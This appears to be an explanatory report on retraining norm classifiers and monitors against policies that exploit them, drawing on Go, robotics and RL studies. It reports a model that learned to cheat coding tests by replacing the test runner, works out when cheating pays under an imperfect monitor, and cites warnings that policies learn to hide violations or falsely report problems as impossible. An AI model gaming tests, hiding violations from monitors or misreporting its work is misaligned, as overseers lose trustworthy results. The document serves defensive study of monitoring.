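A reward model has to rank good responses against each other, because the policy keeps optimising for whatever scores highest. A norm classifier's task is easier because it only has to separate violations from acceptable behaviour, and the task reward ranks the acceptable options. For norm classifiers, the delay before exploitation with Adv-RM is therefore more relevant than the small rise in best-case quality.

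False alarms, however, can do more harm in a norm classifier than in a reward model. A policy can usually write another good answer if a reward model underrates one, but a robot has to take a longer route if a norm classifier rejects the only permitted shortcut. Of the methods compared here, only Pathmanathan and Huang's deliberately searches for acceptable outputs with unfairly low scores, and this search may suit norm classifiers better than reward models. A norm classifier should label a garbled refusal "acceptable" because it breaks no safety norm, even though it is poorly written.

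Some cases will have no right label until people decide what the norm permits. If the remaining failures that Liang and colleagues found are ambiguous in this way, a stronger attacker would only produce more of them.

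## Why can loopholes remain after the search stops finding them?

When an attacker stops succeeding, either the classifier has no loopholes left or the attacker can't find them. Adv-RM ended its loop after two rounds based on this kind of evidence. A failed search puts an upper bound on one attacker's success rate, but it is weak evidence about how many loopholes remain.

The bound for random samples of labelled states also applies to attacks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. A 1% success rate may still be too high, since it would mean about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts.

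The bound doesn't apply to a different or stronger attacker. Even training the same attacker a second time may produce different behavior. To estimate the chance that another run would find a loophole, we have to count training runs instead of attempts.

| Training runs, none of which found a loophole | Chance that another run finds one could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
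| 300 | 1% |

These figures apply only to runs with the same method, computing budget and settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 versions of one attacker, which differed only in their settings. Versions that worked against one defence often failed against another. An attacker tuned against last round's classifier may therefore fail against the new one simply because its settings no longer suit the target.

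### Nine rounds of Go

The board game Go provides a severe test of repeated retraining. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing it. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness through retraining. KataGo is a player rather than a norm classifier, but it also relies on learned judgements that an attacker can exploit.

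In each round they trained the program further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved program. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on.

It did much worse against new attackers. The table gives the program's search in "visits", a measure of how much it looks ahead before each move. It already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

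| Attacker | Program's search (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The fresh attacker started from an early version of the original attacker and had never played the programs from the intermediate rounds. Its training took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. At 4,096 visits, it won 4% of games against the defended program, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended one, so retraining did help. But anyone who tested only the fresh attacker at that level would have missed the weakness that the ninth-round attacker exploited.

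Some of the earlier programs also seemed more robust than they were. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they were trained to beat, but the ninth-round attacker later beat those programs too, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had got stuck during training and that the programs were no more robust than the final one. A loop that stopped at the first failed attack could have ended in round five with the weakness still there. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, describes a related problem in which an attacker rewarded only for the defender's losses may stop improving, and the defender then overfits to a weak opponent.

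All nine attackers used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The program did not carry over what it had learned from one kind of ring to the next, even though people find the differences minor. A huge number of ring positions are possible, they rarely arise when the program plays itself, and each round supplies examples of only one or two kinds. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find a way to produce it with less computing.

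KataGo's developers had meanwhile added ring positions to its regular training. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to needlessly give away two stones. The developers also added examples of that attack, but another ring attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Changing the program's design has brought mixed results. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network. At 512 visits, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program now searched with 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined transformer layers with the older type of network. On 24 games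 supplied by the original attackers, this lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. That improvement on fixed games may not carry over to an attacker trained against the new design, since the resistance of Tseng and colleagues' program did not.

### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a learned decoder, a classifier that diagnoses errors in a quantum computer. One round of retraining cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and successful attacks at the decoder's main weak point fell by 96%. A new attacker, trained against the retrained decoder, then found a weak point that the first had not used.

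Results for language models are more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model together with its own attacker, then tested it with three outside methods for getting harmful answers. Success rates fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0% for the two methods that write readable prompts, and from 61.6% to 25.3% for the third, which does not aim for readable text. The protection carried over to attacks not used in training and was strongest against readable prompts, the main focus of the defence. *Position* (2025), however, argues that adversarial defences in general respond to specific attacks and typically offer little resistance to other kinds.

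### Errors that no further round can remove

Even a perfect search can't correct an error that the labellers don't recognize. Suppose the post-office clerk learns a phrase that is insulting in one customer's dialect, and none of the labellers speaks it. The search may find every use of the phrase, but the labellers will mark each one acceptable. Retraining on those labels then makes the classifier more confident that the phrase is acceptable.

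More labellers help only if they make different mistakes. If three labellers each miss 10% of violations independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If all three miss the same 10%, the vote misses it too, and the policy can learn to commit those violations. A model judge carries the same risk, especially if it shares a base model with the classifier.

Other errors remain because the classifier's inputs don't show the difference between a violation and acceptable behaviour. Suppose the clerk may open a customer's file only if the customer has given permission by phone, and the classifier sees only the clerk's screen. A permitted opening and a forbidden one look identical, so the classifier must give both the same violation probability p.

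Suppose opening a file earns 3, leaving it closed earns 0, and the penalty weight λ is 10. If 20% of the opened files lack permission, an accurate classifier gives every opening a p of 0.2. Opening any file then scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the clerk opens files whether or not it has permission. Suppose this raises the share without permission to 50%. Retraining raises p to 0.5, opening a file scores −2, and the clerk stops opening files altogether, including those customers have asked it to open. More labels can change p, but only new information, such as the phone record, can distinguish openings with permission from those without.

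### Perfect, degraded and learned monitors

*Steering RL Training* used detectors of cheating in programming tasks to measure how good a monitor needs to be. The detectors stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test retraining. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, earned a reward for code that passed a set of tests, but it could pass by replacing the function that ran them. Before training, it attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. With no monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 100 training steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

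The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor, with three training runs for each combination. One subtracted a penalty from flagged answers, and the other, called screening, left them out of training. Besides a perfect monitor, they tested copies with some verdicts deliberately flipped, a probe that read the model's internal activations, and a language model as judge. With penalties, the results were:

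| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% |
| Perfect, with 10% of verdicts flipped | 90% | 15% on average; one of three runs learned to cheat |
| Probe | 80% | 0% |
| Perfect, with 30% of verdicts flipped | 70% | No run above 20% |
| Language model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% |

Screening was less reliable than the penalty. Cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs, compared with one penalty run, and even perfect screening left a cheating rate of 0.9%.

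A monitor's accuracy predicted how well the model learned to program, with a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening, but it did not reliably predict how much the model cheated. The language model judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but was wrong about half the time overall, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. It kept cheating low but also hindered honest learning.

The failed run with the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.5, passing the tests added 3, and a flag subtracted 3. Cheating therefore earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of

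0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so cheating was the better choice on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. More generally, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the share of cheating the monitor catches, which here is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. But a larger penalty also takes away more reward each time the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

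The flipped verdicts were random, so the model couldn't learn which cheating answers would get through. But a learned classifier's mistakes usually follow patterns that a policy can exploit. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while it changed little in the others. There were too few runs to establish the cause.

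The probe worked well in all three penalty runs that used it, with at most three cheating answers out of about 51,000 in each. But three runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63% in further runs.

### Can more monitors solve the problem?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that training against a monitor can teach a policy to conceal violations instead of avoiding them. The survey describes this as part of a longer process in which the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. Each repair to the evaluator changes the conditions under which the policy trains, and the policy's new behaviour determines what the evaluator learns next. Because the two can settle on shared shortcuts, the survey stresses the need for information from outside this process. It cites work in which a model's own reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, so human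 preference data was still needed.

There is a more general argument that adding monitors can't finish the job. Suppose engineers add a second monitor, with estimate m and weight μ, so that the policy trains on

r − λp − μm.

This is still a reward, and the policy maximises it as it did the old one. If both monitors miss the same violation, a strong enough search will find it, and a third monitor would have its own errors. Retraining the monitors alongside the policy helps, but they learn what people want from a limited supply of human labels, while the policy can collect as many scores as the computing budget allows.

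Every real search is limited, and training reinforces only what the policy finds, so the policy may never learn a loophole that is harder to find than honest success. On this view, engineers need to make violations harder than doing the task properly, which is more achievable than designing a reward without errors.

The programming experiment only partly supports this reply. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems honestly, which made honest success more than 200 times as common as attempts to cheat. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat anyway, because cheating also worked on problems it couldn't solve. With the probe and a penalty, it didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs. A loophole therefore has to be unattractive even on the hardest tasks, where the model may not be able to succeed honestly.

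Giving the policy an honest way to decline such tasks could help. In the failed run described above, a reward of 1 for correctly reporting that a problem was impossible would have exceeded the 0.8 for cheating but remained far below the 3.5 for a solution. Someone would have to check the reports, or the policy could learn to call difficult problems impossible.

### New errors in robot controllers

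Making a system robust can also create new errors. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a wheeled robot that followed a person. They trained its controllers, not a norm classifier, to perform the task and to withstand worst-case inputs.

One network steered the robot using a laser scanner. The safety rule prohibited driving forward when something was within 20 centimetres ahead. Lechner and colleagues enforced increasingly strict versions of this rule, each covering more of the possible scans, and tested each resulting controller in seven scenarios, such as driving round a table or through a narrow hallway.

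| Safety training | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The controller without safety training completed every scenario, but an artificial scan could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The other three controllers were immune to such attacks but worse at ordinary driving.

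Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. Transient errors are isolated mistakes surrounded by correct decisions, systematic errors affect all inputs, and conditional errors affect only inputs in one region. Their theory predicts that safety training tends to cause conditional errors near the edge of the protected region. In the tests, the level 1 and level 2 controllers failed only while driving forward, which fits that prediction.

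A second network recognised the person's gestures from camera images. Training it to resist tiny changes to the images produced transient errors instead. Across the seven scenarios, the network misread two gestures without this training, two with the weaker version of it, and 18 with the stronger version.

These results come from one robot in seven scenarios, and the controllers' errors are not directly comparable to a norm classifier's. But the steering result resembles the false alarms that one-sided training data can cause, and either change would count as an improvement in a test that measures only successful attacks.

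### How to test a retrained classifier

A useful test begins by freezing the classifier, including its cutoff and penalty weight. The testers then need to do five things:

1. **Use unseen attackers.** Train several kinds that played no part in the retraining, and tune each one against this classifier. Include ordinary task policies trained from scratch, since they show which missed violations actually pay.
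2. **Use fresh random seeds.** Repeat each kind of attack many times and report the number of runs and the worst result as well as the average. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* used three seeds for each of the 432 settings of one attacker.
3. **Increase the attackers' strength.** Train them for longer, use larger models where possible, and report how success changes with computing. In Go, an attack that took less than 5% of the defender's computing was enough to expose the weakness.
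4. **Get independent labels.** Ask people who did not label the training data, and show them relevant facts that the classifier can't see, such as the phone record in the clerk example.
5. **Count false alarms separately.** Test acceptable behaviour that resembles recent counterexamples, along with a sample of what the classifier rejects. Report how much task reward the false alarms cost.

If the test finds a loophole, the new counterexamples can go into the next round of training. The attacker that found them then no longer counts as unseen, so the next test needs a new attacker.
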